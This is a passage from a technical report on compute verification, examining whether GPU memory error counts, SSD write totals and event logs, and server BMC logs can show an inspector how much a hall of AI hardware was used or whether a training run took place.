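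Their counts also give a rough estimate of how much use affects the error rate. GPUs in use accounted for 94 errors and 22,178 of the random moments, while GPUs not in use accounted for 72 errors and 27,785 moments. The error rate was therefore about 1.6 times as high for GPUs in use, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.2. The true effect of use could be larger, because some errors on unused GPUs may have originated in an earlier job and gone unnoticed. An inspector can see when the GPU logged an error but not when the bit flipped.

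Memory errors seem more closely related to large swings in power than to a steady load. In the 15 minutes before an error, the gap between a GPU's highest and lowest power draw averaged 33 watts wider than at other times. This was the only one of the 90 measures the researchers tested that passed their strict threshold for statistical significance.

They also propose that lifetime use makes a GPU more prone to errors. That would be very helpful to an inspector, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two measures of lifetime use differed between GPUs with and without errors, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.016. Neither is below the strict threshold of 0.00057, so the researchers multiply them to get 0.00018. But the product of two p-values is not a p-value. Fisher's standard method for combining independent results gives about 0.0017, which is still above the threshold.

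The evidence linking errors to applications is also weak. Five of 270 combinations of user and project had unusually high error rates, and at least four of the five used mixed-precision arithmetic, which is common in AI training. However, those five had only six errors in total, and a few of the 270 might stand out by chance. Delta's engineers noticed that one kind of error often accompanied heavy machine-learning benchmarks, but it occurred in the small management processor inside the GPU, not in its memory. That error appears in the server's log, which the operator controls.

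#### What older studies found

*Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) summarizes a 2009 study in which more than 8% of server memory modules had errors each year. Most of the errors came from permanent faults rather than passing disturbances, contrary to what engineers had believed. Temperature had little effect once the researchers accounted for other factors. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) later identified chip density and workload type as other factors that affect server memory.

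Early GPUs had no ECC. In *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, Haque and Pande (2009) ran a memory test on more than 20,000 computers whose owners had volunteered them for scientific computing. Two-thirds of the GPUs showed errors, and the rate depended strongly on board design. The test wrote patterns to memory and checked them, so it would have found errors that ordinary use might miss.

On Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, researchers first suspected that heat caused GPU errors. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a later analysis which found that a GPU's lifespan depended on its cabinet and its position inside the cabinet. The Summit data weaken the case for heat, because Oles and colleagues found no significant link between higher temperatures and double-bit errors. Titan's errors also followed a regular pattern over time, but Zhu and colleagues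 found no such pattern on the newer machines. An error rate from Titan or a rule about hot GPUs would therefore be a poor guide for an inspector examining a hall of H100s.

### Turning a count into hours

If errors occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k errors is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, and the probability of none is e^(−λ).

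At a rate of 0.05 errors per GPU per year, which lies between Delta's two rates, the probability that a heavily used GPU runs for a full year without an error is e^(−0.05), or about 0.95. Finding no errors on a single GPU therefore reveals almost nothing about its past use.

A large fleet is much more informative. Among 10,000 such GPUs, the inspector should expect 500 errors in a year. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, here about 22, so the total should fall between about 455 and 545 in 95% of cases. If the GPUs had worked for only half the year and logged nothing while idle, the expected total would be 250. The inspector could easily tell a half year of use from a full one and estimate the hours of use to within about 10%.

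The hall from the earlier example is much smaller. Its 1,000 GPUs could have worked for 2.16 million GPU-hours in 90 days, or about 247 GPU-years, for which the expected total is 12 errors. Chance alone could easily produce any total from 6 to 20.

### Where the calculation breaks down

#### A few GPUs produce most of the errors

On Delta, Zhu and colleagues counted 173,936 corrected errors across 849 GPUs in 388 days, an average of 205 per GPU, but 806 of the GPUs had none. If the errors had followed a Poisson distribution with the same rate for every GPU, practically every GPU would have had some. A single day in August 2023 accounted for 65% of the total. On Perlmutter, 35 of 7,604 GPUs produced all 17,926 double-bit errors.

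Averages can hide how unevenly errors are spread across devices. *RangeGuard* cites a Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators, which averaged 35 memory errors per device per month. Corrected errors work out at an average of about 16 per GPU per month on Delta and about 85 on Perlmutter, although roughly 95% of the GPUs on each machine recorded none.

Testing can leave even more lopsided records. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the Delta research, reports 38,905 errors that GPUs failed to contain. One GPU produced 99% of them, mostly before the system opened to users.

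Summit's double-bit errors were less clustered, and they can be used to estimate how much clustering increases the uncertainty. Of 295 errors, 216 occurred on 33 GPUs, and the worst GPU had about 31. If GPUs fail independently, the variance of the total is roughly the sum of the squares of the individual GPUs' counts. For Summit that sum is at least 2,110, compared with 295 under the Poisson assumption, so the standard deviation is at least 2.7 times as large. With the same clustering, the inspector's range for 10,000 busy GPUs would widen from 455–545 to about 380–620.

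An inspector could reduce the problem by counting the GPUs with new errors instead of the errors themselves. Counting retired pages and remapped rows also helps, because a GPU normally takes a faulty location out of use only once. On Summit, 1,430 page retirements were spread over 1,011 GPUs, and the worst GPU had only 2.6% of them. Failed retirements were much more concentrated. One GPU produced 73% of Summit's 35,791 failed retirements during a single job, apparently because the program kept reading the same bad page.

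#### Rates differ from one fleet to another

Zhu and colleagues found that the rate of double-bit errors was more than 2,500 times as high on Polaris as on Delta. Most of that gap comes from bursts. If each burst counts as one event, Polaris had 44 events in 14.66 million GPU-hours and Delta had two in 7.32 million, which makes the rate on Polaris about 11 times as high. That ratio is uncertain because Delta had only two events. The stored totals don't separate bursts from isolated errors, so an inspector with two readings would be comparing counts that include every error in a burst.

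Suppose the inspector finds eight new uncorrectable errors among the hall's 1,000 H100s. At the rate for Delta's H100s, eight errors correspond to about 710,000 GPU-hours, a third of the maximum the hall could have run in 90 days. At the rate for the Llama 3 run, they correspond to 2.36 million GPU-hours, which exceeds that maximum. Eight errors could therefore suggest either light or constant use, even before allowing for chance or clustering. Both rates are for H100s, so knowing the GPU model doesn't remove this uncertainty.

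#### Idle GPUs have errors too

The simple calculation assumes that an idle GPU logs no errors. If the Summit estimate is right, a GPU in use has errors at about 1.6 times the rate of one that is on but unused. In a year, 10,000 idle GPUs would then produce about 306 errors, and 10,000 busy ones 500. The inspector would have to estimate use from a gap of 194 errors instead of 500.

Suppose the total is 400 errors. If idle GPUs had no errors, the inspector would conclude that the fleet was busy 80% of the time. With an expected idle total of 306, the estimate falls to about 49%. The plausible range for the Summit ratio makes this estimate far less certain. At a ratio of 2.2 the estimate is 63%, but at 1.2 a completely idle fleet should have had 417 errors, so a total of 400 would be consistent with no use at all.

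The idle rate probably also depends on what the GPUs in a particular hall do while idle. Frequent restarts would scrub the memory more often, and health checks might read parts of it. Without tests on the same GPU model under the same conditions, the inspector would be guessing at the idle rate.

### What a fleet total can distinguish

Errors are better evidence of whether a fleet was on than of how hard it worked. Any new error contradicts a claim that the hall was switched off, and a lack of new errors can be strong evidence that the fleet was not in use, if it is large enough. At 0.05 errors per GPU per year, about 190 of 10,000 busy GPUs should have new errors after a year if the errors cluster as they did on Summit. Finding none would be very hard to reconcile with a year of work, even if the fleet's true error rate were ten times lower, unless the operator had switched ECC off.

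The absence of errors is weaker evidence in the hall of 1,000 GPUs. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of GPUs with new errors after 90 days of constant work is about five, and the probability of none is about 1%. If the hall's error rate were a third of the assumed one, as the difference between Delta and Meta suggests it could be, the probability would rise to about 21%.

Distinguishing busy GPUs from idle ones takes far more data. With Summit's clustering and its ratio of 1.6, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 380–620 errors over a year if busy and 210–400 if idle. These ranges barely overlap, so the inspector might be able to tell the two cases apart if both rates were known. For 1,000 GPUs over 90 days, the expected totals are 12 and 8, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation.

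An inspector could get a better error rate from the hall's own history. If the operator had previously declared a year of heavy use and the inspector had grounds to believe it, errors from that year would show how error-prone those boards were. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the fleet, but not the uncertainty caused by bursts of errors. Zhu and colleagues found that most affected GPUs on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks and that the affected GPUs changed over time, so last year's errors poorly predict which boards will have them this year.

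No total reveals what the GPUs were computing, or whether the whole fleet worked for one month or a third of it for three.

The error total can still help check Time Run, the GPU's count of seconds with its driver loaded. If Time Run shows only 50 hours for each of the hall's 1,000 GPUs, those 50,000 GPU-hours should produce about 0.6 uncorrectable errors at the rate for Delta's H100s. New uncorrectable errors on 12 different GPUs would give the inspector good reason to doubt the 50-hour figure, even if the assumed error rate were several times too low.

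## Can a drive's lifetime write total reveal a training run?

A GPU's running time and error counts can show that it was on, and perhaps that it was busy, but not that it produced anything. Training also leaves a trace on drives, because a run that lasts for weeks has to save its progress in checkpoints. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (Mazzie, 2026) explains that the GPUs in a run work in step, so one failed server stalls the whole job, and without checkpoints the operator loses the GPU-hours already used. A large model's checkpoint can take up several terabytes. Storing it adds that amount to the drive's lifetime write total, and deleting it later doesn't lower the total.

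An inspector with two readings might therefore look for an increase in lifetime writes that the operator can't explain. The size of the increase depends partly on the model, but much more on how many drives share the checkpoints.

### What a drive counts

Most drives in AI servers are solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory and follow the NVM Express (NVMe) standard. According to Intel, these drives report total data read and written in units of 512,000 bytes, rounded up, and leave out metadata, the small extra fields that some systems store with each block. Drives with larger blocks convert their totals to the same units, so an inspector can compare different makes.

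The drive also counts the read and write commands it receives. Microsoft's *NVME_HEALTH_INFO_LOG* notes that combining these counts with the data totals and the busy time gives the drive's average speed. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS, publishes a sample reading, which the table below converts into more familiar terms.

| Field | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data units read | 91,339,349 | 46.8 TB |
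| Data units written | 93,901,982 | 48.1 TB |
| Read commands | 5.66 billion | 8 KB per command on average |
| Write commands | 2.64 billion | 18 KB per command on average |
| Busy time | 4,485 minutes | 75 hours |
| Power-on hours | 824 | 34 days |
| Power cycles | 904 | Less than an hour of power each time, on average |
| Percentage used | 11% | About a ninth of the drive's rated life |

While busy, this drive moved about 350 megabytes a second. Its many short sessions suggest a laptop or a test machine rather than a server that ran continuously for months.

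The average size of a drive's write commands gives a hint about the kind of work it was used for. In a checkpoint benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry group that tests AI hardware, each process writes files of hundreds of megabytes or more. An operating system would probably send such files to the drive in commands of hundreds of kilobytes, not 18 kilobytes. A large average would suggest that the drive stored big files, but it wouldn't show what was in them.

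A drive's "percentage used" value estimates how much of its rated life it has used, and it can exceed 100. The Open Compute Project publishes shared designs for data centre hardware, and its *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification v2.5* requires drives to base this estimate on how often they have erased and rewritten their flash, not on how long they have had power. A drive that is on but idle should therefore show almost no change. Stenfort (2025), in *OCP Storage Project Update*, lists Meta and Microsoft, two of the largest data centre operators, as supporters of the specification's first version, with Dell and HPE joining for the second.

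Hard drives, which store data on spinning disks, often follow an older standard called ATA (ISO/IEC, *ATA Command Set*, fifth version, 2024). Freosan Studios' *Device Statistics* lists the comparable figures for ATA drives, including sectors read and written, power-on hours and power-on resets. An inspector has to check the sector size before converting sectors to bytes. Some drives use 512-byte sectors and others use 4,096-byte ones, so a wrong guess would make the total eight times too high or too low. Seagate's hard drives also keep a second usage log, FARM, which has exposed used drives on sale with falsified power-on hours.

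### Data sent and data physically written

An SSD usually writes more data to its flash than the host sends it, because flash can't overwrite old data in place. The drive has to erase a whole block at a time, and before erasing, it copies any current data in the block elsewhere. Engineers call the ratio of data physically written to data received "write amplification".

The standard SMART total covers only what the host sent. The Open Compute Project adds a count of bytes physically written to the flash, including the drive's own housekeeping data, which can be much higher. Readings from one SSD on the website of smartmontools, an open-source tool for reading SMART data, show 1.88 billion sectors received and 19.2 billion written to flash, about ten times as many. Checkpoints seem to cause much less extra writing. Slides from Future of Memory and Storage, a storage industry conference, show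 write amplification, the ratio of flash writes to host writes, rising from 1 to only about 1.4 in a checkpoint test. Large files keep this ratio low because the drive can often erase a whole block without copying anything out of it.

To learn what the server did, an inspector should use the total sent by the host and check it against the total written to flash. If a drive's records show 90 TB received but only 40 TB written to flash, either the drive compresses data or one of the figures is wrong.

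### Dated events

These totals are undated, but some drives also keep a persistent event log with dates. The log is optional in the NVMe standard, but the Open Compute Project requires it. NVM Express describes it as a record of significant events for software and system vendors who didn't make the drive. The events a drive must record include power-ons and resets, firmware updates, overheating, hardware errors, changes to the drive's clock, and the start and end of any command that reformats the drive or securely erases its contents.

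The most useful entry for an inspector is probably the SMART snapshot, a dated copy of the drive's usage totals. If a snapshot from day 50 shows 60 TB more written than one from day 20, the inspector knows the 60 TB was written between those days, without having visited on either.

How well this works depends on how often the drive takes snapshots. The Open Compute Project's list of required events includes snapshots but sets no interval for them. Space shouldn't be a problem, because drives must allow the log to grow to at least 5 MiB (about 5.2 million bytes) and a snapshot needs roughly 540 bytes. If the drive logged nothing else, the log could hold more than 9,700 snapshots, or over a year of hourly ones.

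When the log is full, the drive drops the oldest events first, so an administrator could try to push out old snapshots by generating many trivial events. Some security commands produce a 72-byte entry, and about 73,000 of these would fill 5 MiB. Under the specification, drives should skip an entry that repeats the last one, but a script could get around this by alternating between two commands. This might not work on every drive, since some may limit the space for each kind of event. Even if it worked, the log would consist almost entirely of pointless commands, which the operator would have to explain.

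The drive gets its dates from the host. Its clock loses the time when the power goes off, so the operating system has to set it again, and an administrator can supply a false date. But the drive logs the clock change and lists events in the order they occurred. If an operator sets the clock back two months to make a training run look older, the new entries will have earlier dates than the ones before them. Each snapshot also contains the drive's power-on hours, which don't depend on the clock.

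Some Western Digital drives record activity in much finer detail, but keep that detail only briefly. Debian's *nvme-wdc-smart-add-log* documents a command that shows statistics for each of the last twelve five-minute periods, including the bytes physically written to flash. These statistics could be useful in a surprise inspection, but not months after the activity.

### What ordinary commands can reset

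The NVMe standard defines a command for reading the SMART totals but none for clearing them. The Open Compute Project also requires drives to keep their SMART data and persistent event log through power loss, resets, reformatting and secure erasure. "Percentage used" must never fall below a value the drive has already reported, and the host must not be able to reset the drive's record of how often it has erased its flash blocks.

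SANBlaze's *OCP_2_6_Group_2*, a set of compliance tests for a later version of the specification, checks that the SMART data survive several kinds of erasure. If a drive passes, an operator who erases every checkpoint in these ways still leaves evidence that the drive once stored a large amount of data.

The same tests cover two records that an administrator can clear. One is a count of corrected errors on the connection between the drive and the server, which an inspector is unlikely to need. The other is the history of firmware updates. An operator who had run altered firmware for a few weeks might well want to clear this history, but the persistent event log should contain a separate record of the updates.

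Administrators have more freedom with ATA drives. Some drives mark certain statistics as ones the host can read and then reset. *ATA/ATAPI-8*, a 2013 draft of an earlier version of the command set, also lists a command that disables SMART operations. Drives may differ in whether they keep counting while SMART is off, so an inspector would have to test each model.

An operator can't easily make a used SSD look new either. Under the SANBlaze tests, a drive should leave the factory with its data totals, power-on hours and power cycles at zero, and with a status field showing that it has never been sanitized. "Sanitize" is the standard's term for the most thorough kind of erasure.

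### How much a training run writes

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the optimizer state, which is the information the training algorithm keeps about each parameter to decide its next adjustment. In a common arrangement, each parameter takes 2 bytes and its optimizer state takes 12, so a checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters takes 14 TB. Saving one every 30 minutes for 90 days would produce 4,320 checkpoints, or about 60 PB (60,000 TB).

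Checkpoint sizes in MLPerf Storage, the MLCommons test of storage for AI, are close to this estimate. The benchmark simulates training but writes real data. In version 2.0, the checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is 15 TB, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state. OpenSFS (2026) and Micron both give 18 TB for the largest checkpoint in the benchmark. The next version uses a model with 1.25 trillion parameters. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that one system saved this model's checkpoint in 17.74 seconds at 877.52 GiB a second, which works out at 16.7 TB, or about 13 bytes per parameter.

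Operators differ much more in how often they save. VAST Data's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* describes a training run for an 800-billion-parameter model that saved a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. MLCommons calculates an interval from the failure rate. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 GPUs, had 419 failures of all kinds, or nearly eight a day. To limit the loss from each failure to about 5% of the work done since the previous failure, an operator needs roughly 20 checkpoints between failures. That means saving every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 accelerators and every 1.5 minutes on 100,000.

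The table below assumes the 15 TB checkpoint and a 90-day run. It compares storing the checkpoints on 40,000 drives inside the GPU servers (for instance, eight in each of 5,000 servers) with storing them on a separate system of 1,000 drives. In both cases, each drive receives an equal share of the writes.

| Time between checkpoints | Total written | Each of 40,000 drives | Each of 1,000 drives |
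|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (VAST Data) | 49 PB | 1.2 TB | 49 TB |
| 30 minutes | 65 PB | 1.6 TB | 65 TB |
| 9.3 minutes (MLCommons, 16,000 accelerators) | 209 PB | 5.2 TB | 209 TB |
| 1.5 minutes (MLCommons, 100,000 accelerators) | 1,305 PB | 33 TB | 1,305 TB |

A modern drive can handle far more writes than this. SanDisk's *Redefining the limits for high-performance storage* describes a data centre drive of up to 7.68 TB, rated for one full write a day and sold with a five-year warranty. At the largest capacity, that allows about 14,000 TB of writes over the warranty period.

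With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each drive in the GPU servers uses about 0.01% of that endurance. "Percentage used" is recorded in whole percentage points, so it would stay the same on about 99 drives in 100. The write total would rise by about three million units (1.6 TB), which is easy to see but hard to attribute to training. Over 90 days, that is only 18 GB a day, and logs and software updates might account for that much on some drives.

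On the 1,000 storage drives, the same checkpoints would add 65 TB to each drive's total, or about 720 GB a day. "Percentage used" would rise by a point on roughly half the drives. The real totals would probably be higher, because storage systems keep extra data in case a drive fails. A system that stores two full copies of everything would write 130 TB to each drive.

### Where the checkpoints go

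The same run can therefore show up clearly on one set of drives and barely at all on another. Some operators save first to the drives in the GPU servers and periodically copy checkpoints to shared storage, as VAST Data describes. Others write straight to shared storage. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports a test on the Aurora supercomputer in which 128 of its 1,024 storage servers saved a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds.

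Writes may also be spread unevenly across the drives inside the GPU servers. A large run often trains several identical copies of a model side by side on different data, and the operator needs to save only one. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes save the trillion-parameter model, and each group of eight writes 144 GB per checkpoint. If each server runs eight processes, 128 servers do all the writing. Over 4,320 checkpoints, that adds 78 TB to each of their drives and nothing to the drives in the other 4,872 servers. An average over all 40,000 drives would hide this pattern, so an inspector should look for a small group of drives with similar and unusually large increases.

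The hall of 1,000 GPUs from the earlier sections would be more likely to train a smaller model. The benchmark's checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model is 912 GB. Saving one every 30 minutes for 90 days would write 3.9 TB to each of 1,000 drives. The drive in the first section's example gained 90 TB. Checkpoints of this size, saved at this rate, could explain that only if about 44 drives shared them.

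An operator could keep the totals down by saving checkpoints less often. With a checkpoint every six hours, each drive would write only 0.33 TB in 90 days. At Meta's failure rate, 1,000 GPUs would have about one failure every two days, and each failure would lose three hours of work on average, or about 6% of the running time. The operator could also send checkpoints over the network to storage outside the hall, so that the hall's drives would record no checkpoint writes.

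### Other causes of heavy writing

AI servers also write a lot of data for reasons other than training. Many operators copy data from slower storage onto drives near the GPUs before using it. NVIDIA (2026) describes its AIStore software, which caches frequently used data close to the GPUs. If each server in the hall copied a 40 TB dataset onto its eight drives once, every drive would write 5 TB, more than the 3.9 TB from three months of checkpoints.

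Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, can write far more. As a language model reads a conversation, it computes a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce every later token. A "KV cache" stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. *Understanding and Optimizing KV-cache Management for Long-Context LLM Inference* (Najafi Zadeh, 2026) puts the cache for a single 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model at roughly 30 GB, so a few long conversations can fill a GPU's memory. Software can move the overflow to the server's main memory, but that is also limited and expensive, so *SWARM* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) spreads the cache over several SSDs.

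StorageReview's *The Token-Efficient Path for Long-Context Inference* measured the effect on a server with four GPUs and eight 12.8 TB drives. The test simulated programmers using AI coding agents, whose conversations are long and keep growing. The cache wrote a steady 1.9 GB a second. Because the data was stored twice, each drive received about 41 TB of writes a day, or 3.2 times its capacity.

| Activity over 90 days | Written to each drive |
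|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter checkpoints on 40,000 drives in GPU servers | 1.6 TB |
| 70-billion-parameter checkpoints on 1,000 drives in GPU servers | 3.9 TB |
| One copy of a 40 TB dataset on each server's eight drives | 5 TB |
| Trillion-parameter checkpoints on 1,000 storage drives | 65 TB |
| Inference cache at the rate StorageReview measured | 3,700 TB |

At that rate, an inference cache would write 65 TB to a drive in less than two days. Five such servers, with 20 GPUs in total, would write more data in 90 days than all the checkpoints of the trillion-parameter run combined.

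This was a demanding test under constant load, and many inference services don't move their caches to flash at all. But manufacturers are preparing for heavier use. StorageReview's *ScaleFlux KV Cache SSD Platform Claims 7-10 DWPD and 200 FDP Streams* describes a design that its maker says can withstand between seven and more than ten full drive writes a day for five years. Seagate estimates that a busy inference system could generate about 92 TB of cache data per GPU per day, though not all of it would need to be written to a drive.

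A very high write total is therefore better evidence of inference than of training. This is most a problem under an agreement that caps training but permits inference, because an operator could attribute almost any amount of writing to a cache. The average write size is unlikely to distinguish the two, because a cache can also send data in large pieces. In the StorageReview test, the cache entry for a single token was 124 KiB. The inspector could ask for the inference software's records, but the operator controls those.

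An operator who declared the hall idle can't use this explanation, because neither training nor inference should have been running. The 65 TB of new data on each drive contradicts the declaration, whatever the cause.

### Do read totals tell more?

A training run also reads its training data, but for a language model the amount is small. Fifteen trillion tokens, at four bytes each, take up 60 TB. If 1,000 storage drives together supply that data once, each drive reads 60 GB, about a thousandth of what it writes over the run when checkpoints are saved every 30 minutes.

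Training on images can involve reading far more data than training a large language model. In the latest MLPerf Storage results, StorageReview lists a system that supplied medical scans to 99 simulated accelerators at 543.9 GiB a second, which would amount to 50 PB in a day. High read totals might therefore reveal an image model, but an inspector relying on them could easily miss a large language model.

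Comparing reads with writes is more promising. An operator normally reads a checkpoint back only after a failure, and the MLCommons rule implies about 20 checkpoints between failures. A drive used only for checkpoints might then write 20 times as much as it reads, although the ratio would be much lower if every copy of the model reloaded the checkpoint separately. In the StorageReview inference test, writes peaked at 4.1 GB a second and reads at 1.1 GB a second, a ratio of about four. A cache for training data should have more reads than writes, since copying data closer to the GPUs has little benefit if the data is used only once.

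These ratios could help an inspector decide which explanation to investigate first, but an operator can easily change them. A storage drive with 65 TB written and about 3 TB read looks like a checkpoint store. Reading another 13 TB would make its ratio match the inference test, and would take about 45 minutes at 5 GB a second. Reading causes hardly any wear, so "percentage used" wouldn't reveal the extra reads. A series of SMART snapshots might, if the reads all came just before the inspection.

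### Exchanged drives

Two readings of lifetime writes can be meaningfully compared only if they come from the same drives. Drives cost little compared with GPUs, so an operator could keep a second set just for undeclared work.

If nobody recorded serial numbers at the start, the replacements can be any drives, new or used, with suitable write totals. Chia, a cryptocurrency company whose users fill large numbers of drives, mentions eBay and Craigslist as sources of used drives. An operator could choose used drives with enough power-on hours to look as though they had been in the hall for years.

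Recording both the serial numbers and the totals on the first visit prevents this simple exchange, but not a temporary one. The operator can remove the recorded drives on day 1, train with another set, and put the originals back on day 90. If the operator declared that the hall was off, the returned drives will match that declaration, with no new data and no new power-on hours. The GPUs' Time Run totals would be much better evidence, because the operator can't train without GPUs. If the operator declared that the hall was on but idle, the drives should have gained about 2,160 power-on hours, so the operator would have had to keep them running in another machine to match the declaration.

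Some serial numbers will change because drives fail and are replaced. Chia gives the rated failure rate of data centre hard drives as 0.35% to 0.44% a year, or about one failure among 1,000 drives in 90 days. Real failure rates can be several times higher, but 50 missing drives out of 1,000 would still need an explanation. An agreement could require operators to keep failed drives until the next inspection. This would conflict with the common practice of destroying them to protect customers' data, but it might preserve some useful readings. The Open Compute Project requires a drive to retain its usage records even after a fault has forced it into read-only mode.

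## What does the baseboard management controller log, and for how long?

The log in the baseboard management controller (BMC) has dates, whereas GPUs and drives record mostly totals, which show how much a server ran but seldom when. An inspector with a complete log could learn which days a supposedly unused server started up and shut down. However, many of these logs are short, and an administrator can empty one in a few seconds.

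### A separate computer inside the server

The BMC has its own processor, firmware and non-volatile storage. It is wired to sensors for temperature, voltage and fan speed, and to the circuits that switch the server on and off. It connects to the network through its own port or one it shares with the host.

The BMC can work while the host is off because the power supplies feed it a small standby current whenever they have mains power. It can so log a failed power supply on a server that has been off for weeks. If someone unplugs every power cord, the BMC stops too and can't record a technician opening the case or swapping a part.

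### What the log contains

Each System Event Log (SEL) entry is 16 bytes under the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), the BMC standard from Intel and three other companies.

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Record number |
| 3 | Type of record |
| 4–7 | Date and time, as a count of seconds |
| 8–9 | The controller or software that reported the event |
| 10 | Version of the format |
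| 11–12 | Kind of sensor, and the sensor's number |
| 13 | What triggered the entry, and whether the condition began or ended |
| 14–16 | Details, such as a temperature reading and the limit it crossed |

The most useful events for an inspector are probably starts and stops, such as a power-up, a completed boot or a shutdown. Other codes in the standard cover loss of mains power, errors in the server's main memory, an opened chassis, and the insertion or removal of drives and cards. One code shows that a processor slowed itself to limit heat or power, one of the few signs of heavy work. Manufacturers choose which events their servers log, so an inspector who finds no "chassis opened" entry should check that the server has a switch to detect it.

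IPMI is an old standard. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), the four companies behind it said they planned no further updates and encouraged customers to consider something more modern. The usual replacement is Redfish, which lets software read a BMC's logs over ordinary web connections, as text instead of numeric codes.

Many BMCs support both. On BlueField, the network card with its own BMC, NVIDIA's *System Logs* describes a SEL for hardware events and a broader Event Log that also covers firmware updates, configuration changes and security alerts. Its Event Log examples include someone creating a BMC user account and changing the BMC's network address. Separate commands clear the two logs, so an operator who clears only the SEL may leave useful entries in the Event Log.

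### Reading a log line by line

Suppose the operator declared that the hall of 1,000 GPUs was switched off for 90 days. The hall has 125 servers with eight GPUs each, and the inspector finds this log (invented for illustration) in one of them.

| Time | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:02 | Operating system: graceful shutdown | The server went off, as declared |
| Day 23, 21:40 | Chassis: cover opened | Someone worked inside the server, perhaps to replace a part |
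| Day 23, 22:15 | System boot: started by power-up | The server came on, which contradicts the declaration |
| Day 23, 22:19 | Operating system: boot completed | The server could run programs from this point |
| Day 24, 03:12 | Exhaust temperature: 76°C, above limit of 75°C | The server was giving off a lot of heat, or its cooling was poor |
| Day 24, 03:40 | Exhaust temperature: 74°C, below limit again | The high temperature lasted 28 minutes |
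| Day 38, 11:05 | Main memory: corrected error | The server was on and reading its memory |
| Day 52, 02:17 | Power supply 2: mains power lost | Nothing about use, since this can happen while the host is off |
| Day 64, 18:30 | Operating system: graceful shutdown | The server went off again |

The server was apparently on from day 23 to day 64, or about 980 hours. If the other 124 logs look the same, the hall could have done up to 980,000 GPU-hours of work, about 45% of the maximum for the period. The GPUs' Time Run totals could give a similar limit, but they wouldn't show which six weeks to ask about.

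Only the temperature entries give any evidence of how heavily the server was used, and that evidence is weak. A failed fan or a hot room could also raise the exhaust air temperature above the limit, and a well-cooled server could train a model for six weeks without reaching it.

Real entries can be harder to interpret. Graphcore's *Events and logging*, a guide to a server built around the company's own AI chips, gives the same 75°C limit for exhaust air. That server logs a missing power supply as "Presence detected" and a failed AI chip or network card under "Processor". An inspector would have to check each part's current state to tell whether it had failed or gone missing, and would probably need the manufacturer's guide to know to do this.

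### Which sensor readings does the BMC keep?

A BMC measures power, temperature and fan speed continuously, but the system event log (SEL) normally records a reading only when it crosses a limit. A GPU server could draw several kilowatts for a month without adding an entry. For most sensors, IPMI software can otherwise read only the current value, which doesn't help an inspector who arrives after the work has finished.

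Some manufacturers' BMCs also store a history of temperature or power use. Dell's keep a record of the temperature of the air entering the server and a running total of the electricity it has used, although an administrator can reset the total. HPE's show graphs of recent power use, which help during a surprise visit but don't go back two months.

A lasting energy total would be especially valuable because the GPU's own total resets whenever the driver reloads. NVIDIA's BMC firmware for its DGX H100 and H200 servers provides CPU and GPU energy readings through Redfish. An inspector would need to restart the BMC on a spare server to find out whether those totals survive a restart. The Redfish standard includes an optional lifetime total for such sensors, separate from the total that an administrator can reset, so the parties to an agreement could ask manufacturers to provide it.

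### How long entries last

How far back a log goes depends on its capacity and on how many events the server records each day. NVIDIA's example for BlueField sets the capacity to 300 entries. At 20 entries a day, the log would fill in 15 days. ManualsLib's *Server Management Functional Specifications*, a manual for one server board, gives a capacity of 3,639 entries, which would take about 182 days to fill at the same rate.

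Manufacturers handle a full log differently. BlueField's log overwrites its oldest entries, so an inspector on day 91 would see only about the last 15 days and would miss a run that ended on day 64. The board with 3,639 entries rejects new ones. Supermicro servers also stop logging, according to Fischer's *BMC System Error Log (SEL) Full on Supermicro Server*. If a log that stops when full held 300 entries and the operator had last cleared it on day 1, it would cover only the first 15 days and miss the same run.

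An operator with a full log of this second kind doesn't need to clear or change it to hide a training run, because the BMC will record nothing about the run. The operator can also say truthfully that nobody has touched the log. Stone Group's *Limited SEL Log Storage Space* describes one warning sign, a log with a few thousand entries but no recent ones. The IPMI standard also has an overflow flag that shows whether the BMC has dropped events for lack of space, though not how many or when.

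Twenty entries a day is a lot for a healthy server. The invented log has nine entries in 90 days, and at that rate 300 entries would last more than eight years. Faults can fill a log much faster. If a temperature rose above its limit and fell back below it every minute, the BMC would make 2,880 entries a day and fill even the larger log in about 30 hours. NVIDIA's DGX firmware notes list a fix for a problem in which the NVMe drives could cause the SEL to fill up.

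Those notes don't give the SEL's capacity, which may differ between models and firmware versions. An inspector can estimate it on the spot, because every IPMI-compliant BMC must report how many entries its log holds and how many bytes are free. A log with 120 entries and 2,880 free bytes has room for another 180 entries of 16 bytes each, or 300 in all. Some BMCs use more space per entry; the board with 3,639 entries reserves 95,231 bytes for them, or about 26 bytes each.

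### Manufacturers' longer logs

Dell and HPE supplement the SEL with their own logs. Dell's Lifecycle Log gives a fuller history of the machine because it covers firmware updates, configuration changes and replaced parts as well as hardware faults. Clearing the SEL doesn't erase the Lifecycle Log, but Dell's function for wiping a server before its owner retires or reuses it can.

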